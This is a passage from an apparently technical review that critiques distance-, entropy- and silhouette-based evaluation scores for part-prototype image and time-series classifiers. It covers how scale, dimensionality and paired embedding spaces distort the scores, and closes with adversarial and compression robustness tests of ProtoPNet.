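The running example can't illustrate these measures because all its points lie in the same direction from the origin, so every cosine distance is 0. Suppose instead that, in two dimensions, class A has the prototypes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and class B has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The four distances between the classes are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.46. The distance within each class is 0.20. If A had the two outer prototypes and B the two inner ones, the mean between-class distance would fall to 0.30 and the mean within-class distance would rise to 0.52. Both measures would therefore detect the swap, which ProtoScore misses.

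Schlinge and colleagues treat higher values as better for both measures. A large distance between classes is supposed to mean that the classes are well separated, and a large distance between prototypes within a class is supposed to mean that they represent different parts of the object. The second measure addresses a familiar weakness of part-prototype networks, whose prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts, as Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*.

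An older measure of variety within a class is the diversity score of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez. For N examples it is

diversity = Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (2N), summed over all i ≠ j

where d is a distance in the input space. The sum has N(N − 1) terms but the divisor grows only with N, so larger sets score higher even if their average spread is the same. Measuring in the input space has the advantage that every model faces the same ruler. The disadvantage is that two pictures of one digit, slightly shifted, can be far apart pixel by pixel.

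QuanProto also computes both of its distances with feature vectors in place of prototypes. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding in a test image. Comparing the two versions shows whether the prototypes are more or less spread out than the data around them.

The definitions come from *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which measures the between-class distance for prototypes and for features but gives no formula. Schlinge and colleagues therefore present their equations as an interpretation, and they added the within-class versions themselves. The 2023 paper's "support" prototypes, which lie near the class boundary, are the kind that ProtoScore excludes.

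### Giving shared prototypes a class

The set Pₖ is obvious in ProtoPNet, where every prototype belongs to one species, but other models share prototypes between classes. To treat all models alike, Schlinge and colleagues take the five prototypes that each test image activates most strongly and add them to Pₖ for the image's true class k. Five is roughly the number a user would see in an explanation.

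Under this rule, a misclassified image adds prototypes of the wrong class to those of its true class. The bird dataset has about 18 test images per species, and ProtoPNet misclassifies 30% of them. An average species could therefore gain some 25 prototypes from other species on top of its own ten, and each would count as much as a prototype that every image of the species activates. The within-class distance would then partly measure distances between species.

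When two classes share a prototype, it belongs to both sets, and the formula compares it only with prototypes outside each set. The shared prototype therefore never contributes a zero to the between-class distance. If every class uses every prototype, no prototype lies outside the sets and the distance is undefined.

### Entropy and location

QuanProto also looks at how selectively a prototype responds. It collects the prototype's similarity scores over all test images, divides them by the highest one, and sorts them into ten bins. With h as the share of images in each bin,

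entropy = −Σ h log h, summed over the ten bins

The value is 0 if all scores fall into one bin and about 2.30 (with natural logarithms) if they spread evenly over all ten. Schlinge and colleagues prefer a low value because they take a high one to mean that the prototype has no discriminative pattern.

Lower entropy is meant to indicate a better prototype, but the measure can rank a useless prototype above a good one and a plausible shared one last. A prototype that responds strongly to the 18 photographs of one species, and hardly at all to the other 3,500 or so, has a good entropy of about 0.03. One that responds almost equally to every image has an even better entropy of 0, because all its scores fall in the top bin. A prototype for a red belly, clearly present in 30% of the birds and absent from the rest, gets 0.61.

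The entropy also doesn't depend on class labels, so it would still be 0.03 if the 18 strong responses came from 18 different species. Reporting the share of images in the top bins, and how many of those images come from the same class, would resolve both ambiguities.

The remaining two contrast measures concern location. ProtoPNet and its relatives produce a grid of similarities for each prototype, and QuanProto checks whether different prototypes respond to different places in an image:

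peak distance = |row₁ − row₂| + |column₁ − column₂|

pattern contrast = 1 − (cells active for both prototypes) / (cells active for either)

A cell is active if its similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the grid, is above 0.5. Peaks in row 2, column 3 and row 5, column 4 are 4 cells apart (3 rows plus 1 column). These measures are easier to interpret than latent distances, but they compare where prototypes activate, which can differ from what they respond to. The left and right wings may look the same, and two prototypes on the same beak may respond to different features, one to its colour and the other to its shape.

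### Four models on four datasets

Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, a pruned version of it, ProtoPool and PIPNet. Pruning is meant to remove prototypes that ended up representing the background. ProtoPool gives each class a number of slots and learns which prototype from a common pool to put in each slot. PIPNet has no prototype vectors to measure distances between, so it only has feature distances. Its encoder produces 2,048 numbers for each patch, and a softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1, so each patch is assigned mostly to one of 2,048 prototypes.

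The datasets differ more than is usual in this field:

- CUB200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- Cars196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.
- NICO contributes 12,980 photographs of ten kinds of animal. Schlinge and colleagues split them so that the backgrounds in training and testing differ.
- AWA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The models had to predict 49 visible attributes, several of which apply to any one image.

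All models used ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on another large dataset, as their encoder. Schlinge and colleagues held back 30% of each dataset for testing and split the rest into four folds. They trained each model four times, using a different fold for validation each time. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on birds and cars than originally reported, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute mainly to smaller prototype vectors and class imbalance. The results therefore reflect ordinary rather than ideal training of these architectures.

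ProtoPNet did poorly on contrast. Its prototypes and features lay close together, its prototypes often responded to the same places, and its entropy was high. Pruning hardly changed any of this. ProtoPool's latent space was even more compressed, except on NICO, where the distances between classes were slightly larger. PIPNet had the largest feature distances, almost perfect location contrast, and favourable entropy.

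PIPNet's feature distances depend heavily on its design. Suppose the softmax assigns 95% of one patch to the first prototype, 95% of another patch to the third, and the remaining 5% of each to the second. The shares are (0.95, 0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05, 0.95), and their cosine distance is 0.997. Any two patches that the model assigns firmly to different prototypes will be about this far apart, whether or not they look different to a person. The distance confirms that the softmax works as intended. Location contrast is better evidence that PIPNet has found distinct parts of a bird, but it doesn't show whether a prototype stays on the same part across images.

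The low entropy is more convincing for PIPNet because another result rules out prototypes that respond to everything. For an average bird photograph, only 68 of PIPNet's 858 active prototypes reached a tenth of the strongest response, compared with 1,348 of 2,000 for ProtoPNet and 168 of 205 for ProtoPool.

Schlinge and colleagues conclude from ProtoPNet's small distances that its encoder mainly captures generic shapes and colours instead of meaningful parts. A later use of the same measures shows that the distances alone can't support this conclusion.

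### Distances close to zero

Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, tried to give prototypes clearer boundaries. ProtoMask first runs a segmentation model, which divides an image into regions, and cuts out a rectangle around each region. The encoder then processes every cutout separately, so a prototype can't depend on anything outside its cutout. One version uses the segmentation model SAM2 and another uses SLIT. The training objective adds a diversity loss to ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses:

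diversity loss = exp(−α Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²), summed over the pairs of prototypes in a class

Meinert and colleagues compared ProtoMask with three of the earlier models on birds, cars and dogs, with four training runs each. The table shows the results for birds. Location contrast here is the share of two prototypes' highlighted boxes that doesn't overlap.

| Model | Accuracy | Within-class distance | Between-class distance | Location contrast |
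|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | 73.0% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 22% |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | 60.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 17% |
| ProtoPNet | 68.6% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 55% |
| ProtoPool | 67.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28% |
| PIPNet | 74.4% | – | – | 87% |

Across all three datasets, no model had a between-class distance above 0.03 or a within-class distance above 0.01. Meinert and colleagues could not measure any clustering in the latent space. They suspect the training procedure is responsible, since they had kept the loss weights from the original papers.

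Yet ProtoPNet classified 69% of the photographs correctly among 200 species, while guessing would get 0.5% right, so its latent space must separate the species somehow. A more likely explanation for at least part of the result is that cosine distance is the wrong measure for these models. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine distance is 0.005, which rounds to 0.00. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. ProtoPNet and ProtoMask compute similarity from Euclidean distance, so the shift would not change their decisions.

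If these models' embeddings share a large common component, we would expect near-zero cosine distances even when the classes separate well. Meinert and colleagues don't report whether the embeddings share such a component. Subtracting the mean embedding before computing the cosine would test this, as would using Euclidean distance. The same doubt applies to QuanProto's earlier results, since Meinert and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on birds and cars with the library's default settings. Schlinge and colleagues scale their distance charts either to fixed limits or to the highest value observed, and the second scaling can make tiny differences look large.

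The low location contrast of ProtoMask is a more reliable sign of a problem. Meinert and colleagues think that the segmentation models found few regions that recur from image to image, often just the whole animal, and that many prototypes were duplicates. The diversity loss may have been too weak to prevent this. It depends on the sum of the squared distances, so one distant prototype can make the loss almost zero even if the others coincide. ProtoScore's mean has a similar weakness.

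### Prototypes near the class boundary

Suppose class A and class B in the running example have one prototype each, and the model chooses the class of the nearest one. The model puts the boundary at 16 and classifies all eight embeddings correctly whether the prototypes are the class means (6 and 26), the embeddings closest to the other class (12 and 20) or the embeddings farthest from it (0 and 32). These three models make the same decision for every input, but their contrastivity is 20, 8 and 32 respectively.

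The score is highest for the most extreme pair and lowest for the pair most useful for seeing where the boundary lies. The cases at 0 and 32 would still be better for someone who has never seen either class and needs a clear first impression.

Wang and colleagues argue for prototypes like those at 12 and 20. They start from the support vector machine, an older classifier that draws the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible gap. Only the training points closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses instead push the prototypes away from the boundary. Wang and colleagues call the resulting prototypes trivial and train a second network to learn support prototypes.

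Two additional losses produce the difference. Both compare prototypes of length 1 by their dot product, which for such vectors is 1 minus the cosine distance:

closeness = Σ min p · q, over all pairs of classes

discrimination = Σ max p · q, over all pairs of classes

The minimum and maximum are taken over the prototypes p of one class and q of the other. The support network raises closeness, which pulls together even the least similar prototypes of two classes, while the trivial network lowers discrimination, which pushes the most similar ones apart. In both networks, another loss pushes prototypes of the same class towards right angles to each other, where QuanProto's within-class distance would be 1.

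Wang and colleagues measured the between-class distances to check that these losses had worked. They expected support prototypes to lie closer together than the features nearest to them, and trivial prototypes to lie farther apart. The table shows the results on birds with two encoders.

| Network | Encoder | Distance between prototypes | Distance between nearest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | VGG19 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
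| Trivial | VGG19 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Support | ResNet34 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Trivial | ResNet34 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

This check depends on comparing the two columns, so a higher distance isn't better in itself. QuanProto's rule that both should be as high as possible ignores this comparison. The trivial prototypes also could hardly score higher, because many vectors can't all point away from one another. With 200 classes of equal size, the mean between-class cosine distance can't exceed 1.005.

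The trivial network is clearly better by QuanProto's rule, but it is slightly less accurate than the support network. The support network was more accurate in 24 of 26 comparisons on birds, cars and dogs, though never by more than 0.9 percentage points, and some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. For all six encoders tested, combining one network of each kind gave better results on birds than combining two of the same kind. The two sets of prototypes evidently contain somewhat different information, which is an argument against scoring either set as a defective version of the other.

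The pictures suggest one reason why large distances can mislead. Some trivial prototypes of the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross show the surface of the sea. These patches look very different from the prototypes of woodland birds, so they raise the average distance between classes, but they don't help tell the two albatrosses apart. In a supplementary test, Wang and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's pruning step, which removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come mostly from other classes. Although the support prototypes lie closer to other classes, pruning removed only 409 of them, compared with 701 trivial prototypes and 666 from the original ProtoPNet.

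One support prototype of the Laysan albatross shows the bird's head. Its closest counterpart and closest training patch from another class both show the head of a sooty albatross. A user who sees the two heads side by side can look for the difference. Wang and colleagues chose not to run a user study, arguing that such studies are subjective and hard to reproduce, so whether people learn more from these pairs remains untested.

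An average over all the other classes is the wrong summary for a bird that the model might confuse with one other species. The sooty albatross is one of the 199 species compared with the Laysan albatross, so it contributes about half a percent of the Laysan albatross's between-class distance. An evaluator could instead report, for each class, the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class and how often the model confuses the two classes. When that distance is short, few confusions would suggest that the two prototypes are a useful pair of borderline examples, while many would suggest that the model can't tell the classes apart.

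## Putting the measurements on one scale and comparing models

ProtoScore averages its nine scores into a total, so it needs all of them to run from 0 to 1. Correctness and input completeness are shares and already do. Distances and prototype counts have no upper limit, and Monke and colleagues convert most of them with an exponential:

consistency = exp(−average distance between the model's prototypes and those of retrained copies)

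continuity = exp(−average distance between an input's nearest prototype before and after noise)

compactness = exp(−0.08(M − 1)), for M prototypes

Confidence has the same form and uses the average distance from an embedding to its nearest prototype. A distance of 0 gives a score of 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.37, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05. The formulas therefore treat one unit of latent space as a fairly large distance, regardless of what a unit means in a particular model.

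To measure consistency, ProtoScore trains further copies of the model under the same conditions. It can't compare their prototypes directly because the latent spaces have unrelated coordinates. Instead, it decodes each new prototype into a signal with the copy's own decoder, then encodes that signal with the encoder of the model under test. Decoding and re-encoding adds its own error. Even if retraining reproduced the model exactly, a prototype at 11 might decode to a signal that the encoder places at 11.5. The distance would then be 0.5 and the prototype's consistency 0.61.

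To measure continuity, ProtoScore adds random noise to every input, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of the values. If a tenth of the inputs switch between two prototypes that are 10 apart, the average distance is 1 and continuity is 0.37. If the prototypes are only 1 apart, continuity is 0.90 for the same number of switches.

Compactness doesn't depend on the latent space. One prototype scores 1, four score 0.79 and ten score 0.49. Monke and colleagues chose the factor 0.08 so that ten prototypes would get a mediocre score. ProtoPNet, with 2,000 prototypes, scores almost 0, but so would a model with only one prototype for each of the 200 bird species. The formula counts every prototype in the model, although a user who asks about one bird sees only a few. For models with many classes, the number of prototypes per explanation would be a better basis for the score.

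### Shrinking the latent space

Suppose we divide every coordinate in the running example by 10. The embeddings now lie at 0, 0.2, 1, 1.2 and so on up to 3.2, and the prototypes at 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 and 2.5. Every embedding keeps the same nearest prototype, so a model that classifies by the nearest prototype makes the same decisions.

| Score | Original | Shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean silhouette of the embeddings | 0.79 | 0.79 |
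| Input completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Contrastivity (mean distance) | 13.67 | 1.37 |
| Confidence | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The silhouette and input completeness compare one distance with another, so the scale cancels out. Confidence compares a distance with a fixed unit, so rescaling takes it from very poor to good. Consistency and continuity would rise for the same reason. *Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) includes scale invariance among its axioms for such measures, which means that multiplying all distances by a constant must not change the score. ProtoScore's exponential scores evaluate prototypes rather than clusterings, but the reason for the axiom also applies to them.

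Networks with learned weights can compensate for such a change too. In Li's design, the last layer's weights could become 100 times larger to offset the smaller squared distances, and the decoder could multiply its incoming values by 10. The scale of a latent space is therefore largely a by-product of the architecture and the training objective. MAP's encoder, for instance, has a penalty on the absolute size of the latent values, which is meant to push many of them to zero but also favours a smaller space.

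The effect is large enough to change the published ranking. The best MSP model on ECG200 has a total of 0.64, and the best MAP model has 0.68. By the printed formulas, shrinking the MSP model's latent space tenfold would raise its consistency from 0.60 to 0.95, its continuity from 0.86 to 0.99 and its confidence from 0.66 to 0.96. Its total would reach 0.69 even if contrastivity fell all the way to 0. (The same trick would work for MAP, of course.)

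Contrastivity is the exception among the distance scores, because its printed formula is a plain mean with no upper bound. But the published values stay below 1, and one of the Wafer models shows that they can't be plain means. Its continuity of 0.23 corresponds to an average distance of 1.47 between the prototypes before and after noise, so at least two of its four prototypes must be 1.47 or more apart. By the triangle inequality, the mean distance over all six pairs is then at least 0.73, but the published contrastivity is 0.27. The values must have been rescaled in a way the paper doesn't describe. That rescaling determines whether contrastivity depends on the scale of the latent space in practice, and the public code should show what it was.

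### The equally weighted total

On ECG200, MAP's five totals range from 0.65 to 0.68 and MSP's from 0.56 to 0.64. Monke and colleagues take this as a sign that MAP optimises prototype quality more effectively. But nearly all of the gap comes from input completeness, where MAP has an advantage because it takes its prototypes from k-means. The table gives the mean totals, recomputed from the individual scores, for the five two-class datasets.

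| Dataset | MAP, all nine scores | MSP, all nine scores | MAP without input completeness | MSP without input completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| FordA | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FordB | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Wafer | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| SAWSINE | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without input completeness, the two methods score the same on ECG200 and about the same on the engine-noise data. MAP keeps a clear lead on Wafer and SAWSINE, where its prototypes agree with their inputs' labels much more often. The difference on those two datasets is probably real, but MAP's lead on the other three depends on a single debatable criterion.

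Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because a score that varies more between models has more effect on their order. Compactness is 0.79 for every model in the table, so it has no influence. Input completeness has the widest range of the nine criteria. The criteria also overlap. Cohesion and covariate complexity are both silhouette scores, and confidence and input completeness are both higher when prototypes lie among the data.

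An average also lets a strength in one place pay for a serious weakness in another. The MAP models on SAWSINE trained for different lengths of time:

| Epochs | Correctness | Contrastivity | Printed total | Mean of the nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

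The model trained for only one epoch has the highest printed total, 0.78. Its nine scores average 0.75, so the 0.78 is almost certainly a mistake. Monke and colleagues give 0.76 as the best total in their conclusion, and credit it to both SAWSINE and Wafer, although no Wafer model has a printed total above 0.73. Correcting the total doesn't remove the problem, because the one-epoch model still beats those trained for 5, 10 and 30 epochs and nearly matches the one trained for 50. A quarter of its inputs get a different label than their prototype does, but its high contrastivity score makes up for most of that in the total.

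Other printed totals also need checking. One MSP model on FordB has a printed total of 0.39, but its scores average 0.48, and several totals in the outlier test are off by up to 0.05. These differences are about as large as the gaps between the methods.

It is also hard to know what counts as a good total, because a model can reach 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 with almost no usable structure. The nine MAP models on FordA and FordB have totals between 0.59 and 0.63, though their silhouettes are probably about 0 and their prototypes match the inputs' labels about as often as random guessing would. These totals are as high as or higher than those of three MSP models on ECG200 whose correctness is a perfect 1.00.

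Monke and colleagues themselves warn that a high total can mask a failure in a critical property, and that the criteria have to be read together. They add that the importance of each criterion depends on the use. Contrastivity may matter most for exploring data, while correctness and consistency are crucial in healthcare. ECG200 is medical data, and on those two criteria alone MSP averages 0.74 and MAP 0.60. On that basis MSP would be the better choice for a hospital, although the totals favor MAP. Monke and colleagues propose letting users set the weights as future work. This would make users' priorities explicit, but it wouldn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

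### Scores from different embedding spaces

ProtoScore measures each model in that model's own latent space, a deeper problem that fixing the scale and the weights would not solve. Wang and Ye examined the same practice in deep clustering, where a neural network learns embeddings and an algorithm divides them into clusters. Researchers often compare such models by computing the silhouette of each clustering in its own embedding space, a measure Wang and Ye call the paired score.

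The difficulty is easiest to see with invented numbers. Clustering 1 is closer to the truth than clustering 2, and we compute the silhouette of both in both spaces:

| | Space of model 1 | Space of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering 1 (better) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Clustering 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The silhouette ranks the clusterings correctly here, scoring clustering 1 higher in either space. But when each clustering is scored in its own model's space, model 1 gets 0.60 and model 2 gets 0.70, so the worse clustering gets the higher score. The order reverses because switching spaces changes the score by 0.20, while switching clusterings changes it by only 0.10.

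Wang and Ye's theorem generalizes this. It assumes a measure that, given enough data, almost always ranks clusterings correctly within each of two spaces. It also assumes that the change of space can outweigh any difference between clusterings, with a probability that doesn't vanish as the data grow. The theorem as printed states that, under these conditions, the probability that paired scores rank models correctly never approaches 1. But the proof leaves an exception for cases where the better clustering is also in the space with the higher scores, so it is safer to conclude only that paired scores need not rank models correctly, however much data there is. Rautenstrauch and Ohler, working on single-cell data, also warn against comparing silhouettes across embeddings.

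The remedy is to evaluate every clustering in every space. In the example, the averages over both spaces are 0.70 for clustering 1 and 0.60 for clustering 2, which is the right order. Wang and Ye call this average the pooled score. Their own method, adaptive clustering evaluation (ACE), is more selective:

1. It tests whether the embeddings in each space form more than one peak and drops the spaces that don't.
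2. It groups the remaining spaces by how similarly they rank the clusterings.
3. Within each group, it averages the scores and gives more weight to spaces that agree with many others.
4. It keeps the group with the highest average score.

To test the approach, they trained the deep clustering method JULE with 42 settings on each of eight image datasets, and another method, DEPICT, with 18 settings on each of five. They checked how well ranking the trained models by silhouette matched ranking them by the true labels. The table shows the average rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

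| Clustering method | Paired score | Pooled score | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JULE | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DEPICT | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Paired scores contain some information, but much less than the same silhouettes computed across several spaces. They did worst when Wang and Ye varied the number of clusters. For DEPICT, the paired silhouette's correlation with the true ranking was −0.14, compared with 0.67 for the pooled score and 0.65 for ACE. On photographs of 41 people's faces, paired scores were best at 5 clusters, while ACE scores from several of the measures were best at 40 or 50. With the Davies–Bouldin index, however, simple pooling lowered DEPICT's correlation in the first test from 0.73 to 0.35, whereas ACE raised it to 0.90.

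ACE works only if some of the candidate spaces are trustworthy, and Wang and Ye advise using it with at least ten models. ProtoScore's results on ECG200 would just meet that minimum, with five models of each of two methods. One could compute the silhouettes of each model's reference clusters in all ten latent spaces.

This would measure something slightly different from cohesion. ACE gives two models the same score if they group the heartbeats in the same way, even if one arranges its latent space more loosely. Cohesion is supposed to measure that arrangement, so a pooled score can't simply replace it. However, the theorem rules out treating higher cohesion as evidence that one model has found better groups than another.

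### Twenty dimensions against four

The difference between MAP's 20 latent dimensions and MSP's 4 affects nearly every distance. (On StarLightCurve, the numbers are 30 and 6.)

*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) gave the classic account of distance concentration, the tendency of distances to become nearly equal as dimensions are added. It occurs when the distances from a query point to the other points vary negligibly relative to their average. This happens with many kinds of data, including data with correlated dimensions. Beyer and colleagues saw the contrast between near and far points begin to blur at 10 to 15 dimensions, fewer than MAP's latent space has.

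For example, if points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, two random points are on average 2.7 apart in four dimensions and 6.2 apart in twenty. The standard deviation of the distance is about 1.0 in both cases, so it falls from 36% of the average distance to 16%.

For the silhouette, this is like adding a constant to every distance. The embedding at 0 in the running example has a = 2 and b = 11, so its silhouette is 0.82. If every distance were 20 longer, a would be 22 and b would be 31, and the silhouette would drop to 0.29 even though b − a would still be 9.

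Another problem with the exponential scores is that they fall as the number of dimensions grows. Beyer and colleagues point out that a point is less likely to lie within a fixed small distance of another with every added dimension, because each one adds a term to the distance. Suppose a prototype lies at the centre of a round cloud of points with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The average distance to it is 0.38 in four dimensions and 0.88 in twenty, so confidence falls from 0.69 to 0.41, even though the prototype is ideally placed in both cases.

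The published scores fit this on the engine-noise data, where MAP's confidence lies between 0.39 and 0.43 and MSP's between 0.49 and 0.79. On ECG200 the order is mostly reversed, so dimension isn't the only influence, and the scale of each latent space may matter more. Input completeness tends to get easier in twenty dimensions. Some of ProtoScore's criteria therefore favour MSP's small space while others favour MAP's large one, and these biases may not cancel in the total.

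Distances don't always concentrate in high-dimensional spaces. If all the coordinates rise and fall together, the points lie on a line and behave as if there were one dimension. MAP's penalty may set many coordinates to zero, so its space could effectively have fewer than 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues also exempt data in tight, well-separated clusters, because a query inside a cluster is much closer to that cluster's members than to anything else. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives cases in which the relative contrast between distances vanishes but a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very likely to be the right one. A 20-dimensional model can therefore assign inputs to the right prototypes even as its scores approach those of a space without structure.

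Cosine distance, which QuanProto uses, does not avoid this problem. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that angles, like distances, lose contrast as the number of dimensions grows. The cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.50 in four dimensions and 0.22 in twenty, so more pairs are close to a right angle in the higher-dimensional space.

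### Making the scores comparable

The simplest precaution is to train both methods with the same number of latent dimensions. Training a MAP model with 4 dimensions and an MSP model with 20 would show how much of the published difference comes from the methods rather than the number of dimensions. If a method needs a particular number of dimensions to work, an evaluator can at least score it at several.

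Differences in scale are also easy to remove by dividing every distance by a typical distance between embeddings before applying the exponential. In the running example, the mean distance over all pairs of embeddings is 14.57, so confidence becomes exp(−2.25/14.57) = 0.86 and contrastivity becomes 13.67/14.57 = 0.94. Both stay the same when the space shrinks. The median would be a safer divisor than the mean, since a few outliers can inflate the mean.

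Another option is Ackerman and Ben-David's relative margin, which divides each point's distance to its closest centre by its distance to the second closest and averages the results. With the prototypes as centres, the running example gives 0.27, and moving the last prototype from 25 to 31 improves this to 0.11 (lower is better). The measure needs no exponential or choice of unit. But two prototypes placed close together get a poor margin even if both are good examples, so the measure partly penalises redundancy.

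Dividing by a typical distance doesn't undo concentration. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, set out what a measure needs if it is to compare different datasets. Their question was how well class labels match clusters, but two latent spaces are in effect two datasets. Four axioms require that the score doesn't depend on:

- the number of points
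- a constant added to every distance
- the number of classes
- the range of values that a particular dataset allows

The second axiom addresses concentration. The silhouette violates it, as the drop from 0.82 to 0.29 shows. Jeon and colleagues adjusted six common measures, including the silhouette, to satisfy all four axioms. In their experiments, the adjusted versions measured the match between labels and clusters better than the originals, both within and across datasets.

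The last axiom requires a common range, with the worst and best possible cases at its ends. For ProtoScore, a class with no subgroups roughly represents the worst case. Its cohesion is about 0.53 in twenty dimensions, as in MAP, and 0.63 in four, as in MSP. The best cohesion on ECG200 is 0.66 for MAP and 0.73 for MSP. When each model's baseline is set to 0 and a perfect score to 1, these become 0.28 and 0.27, and MSP's apparent lead disappears. The baseline assumes round classes that lie far apart, so the exact figures mean little. A proper baseline would run the same k-means search on random data with the same number of points, classes and dimensions.

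The fairest test of the prototypes themselves would compare them in a shared space. ProtoScore's consistency score already includes the necessary steps. An evaluator could decode the prototypes of both methods into signals, encode all of them with one encoder, and compute input completeness and confidence there. This would also bring the scores closer to the decoded signals that users see. Some MSP prototypes would probably land far from their original positions, given how often their decoded signals get a different label. The choice of encoder could favour one method, so repeating the test with encoders from several models would be wise, as Wang and Ye do with their clusterings.

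None of these corrections justifies adding the scores together. Schlinge and colleagues report each of QuanProto's measures separately and state whether higher or lower is better, so readers can decide how much each one matters. Someone choosing a model for a hospital could set a minimum for correctness and compare only the models that reach it. With a minimum of 0.85 on ECG200, all five MSP models and three of the five MAP models would remain.

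A separate report should also include the variation between training runs. Monke and colleagues observe that MSP models on FordB with nearly the same validation loss get quite different prototype scores. These models were trained for different numbers of epochs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. ProtoScore already trains extra copies of each model to measure consistency. Scoring those copies too would show whether the gap between two methods is larger than the gap between two runs of the same method.

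## Comparing cluster-based scores with object parts and human judgement

Scores computed in a shared latent space and put on a common scale would still depend on the assumption that a short distance indicates resemblance. Chen and colleagues supported this assumption for ProtoPNet by looking at the image patches closest to a few prototypes. One prototype's nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They reported that a prototype's nearest patches generally matched in this way.

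A silhouette score doesn't measure whether neighbours in latent space look alike. The pair {0, 2} in the running example would score the same whether it came from two patches showing heads or from one showing a head and one showing a belly. Checking whether the patches look alike requires either labels for object parts or human judgement.

### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, required that ProtoPNet score two patches as similar if and only if a person sees them as similar. They tested each direction of this equivalence separately, on networks trained with the usual bird photographs.

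For the first test, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. An algorithm adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's similarity to another patch, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher similarity than before, but still classified the species correctly.

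Hoffmann and colleagues tested this attack on 200 photographs. They targeted the five best-matching prototypes in each and counted a success if at least one moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and on 93.0% with the larger ResNet-34. The test shows that closeness in latent space doesn't guarantee resemblance. It doesn't measure how often closeness misleads on ordinary photographs, because the attack's noise doesn't occur by accident.

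The second test is closer to everyday conditions, where training images might come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to all images of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species alone. After training, they compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The two versions look nearly identical to a person, but without the compression, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply and a different prototype often became the best match. Accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%.

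The network had evidently learned to associate compression with certain species, while its explanations pointed to parts of birds. The ResNet-18 version reached 80.2% with this extra cue, compared with 75.8% after normal training. A cue that makes classes easier to separate would probably also improve their cohesion and contrast scores, and no user could see the reason in the prototypes.

### Training against the gap

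Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0% for ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. For compression, they gave every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species. The similarities became much steadier, and accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3%, slightly above that of normal training. With ResNet-34, accuracy was about two points lower.

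Later models build some of this robustness into training. PIPNet is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. Schlinge and colleagues tested its stability by changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and adding noise, mild compression and blur, all at once. PIPNet's prototypes changed less in location and strength than those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. This result is useful for ordinary photographs, but unlike Hoffmann's attack, the test did not search for the network's weak spots.

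In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Huang, Xue and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder's deeper layers. ProtoPNet treats each cell of its grid as a description of the corresponding patch of the photograph, but deep layers may not preserve this correspondence. Early layers preserve it better, so they added a loss that makes the pattern of similarities between cells in a deep layer resemble the pattern in an early one. They also stopped one species' prototypes from influencing another species' score.

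A more radical design, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), fixes the prototypes before training starts. It gives each class five axes of the latent space, all at right angles to one another and to those of every other class. The encoder has to learn features that fit these axes. At each location in the image, the prototypes share a fixed total of activation, so a strong match for one leaves little for the others.

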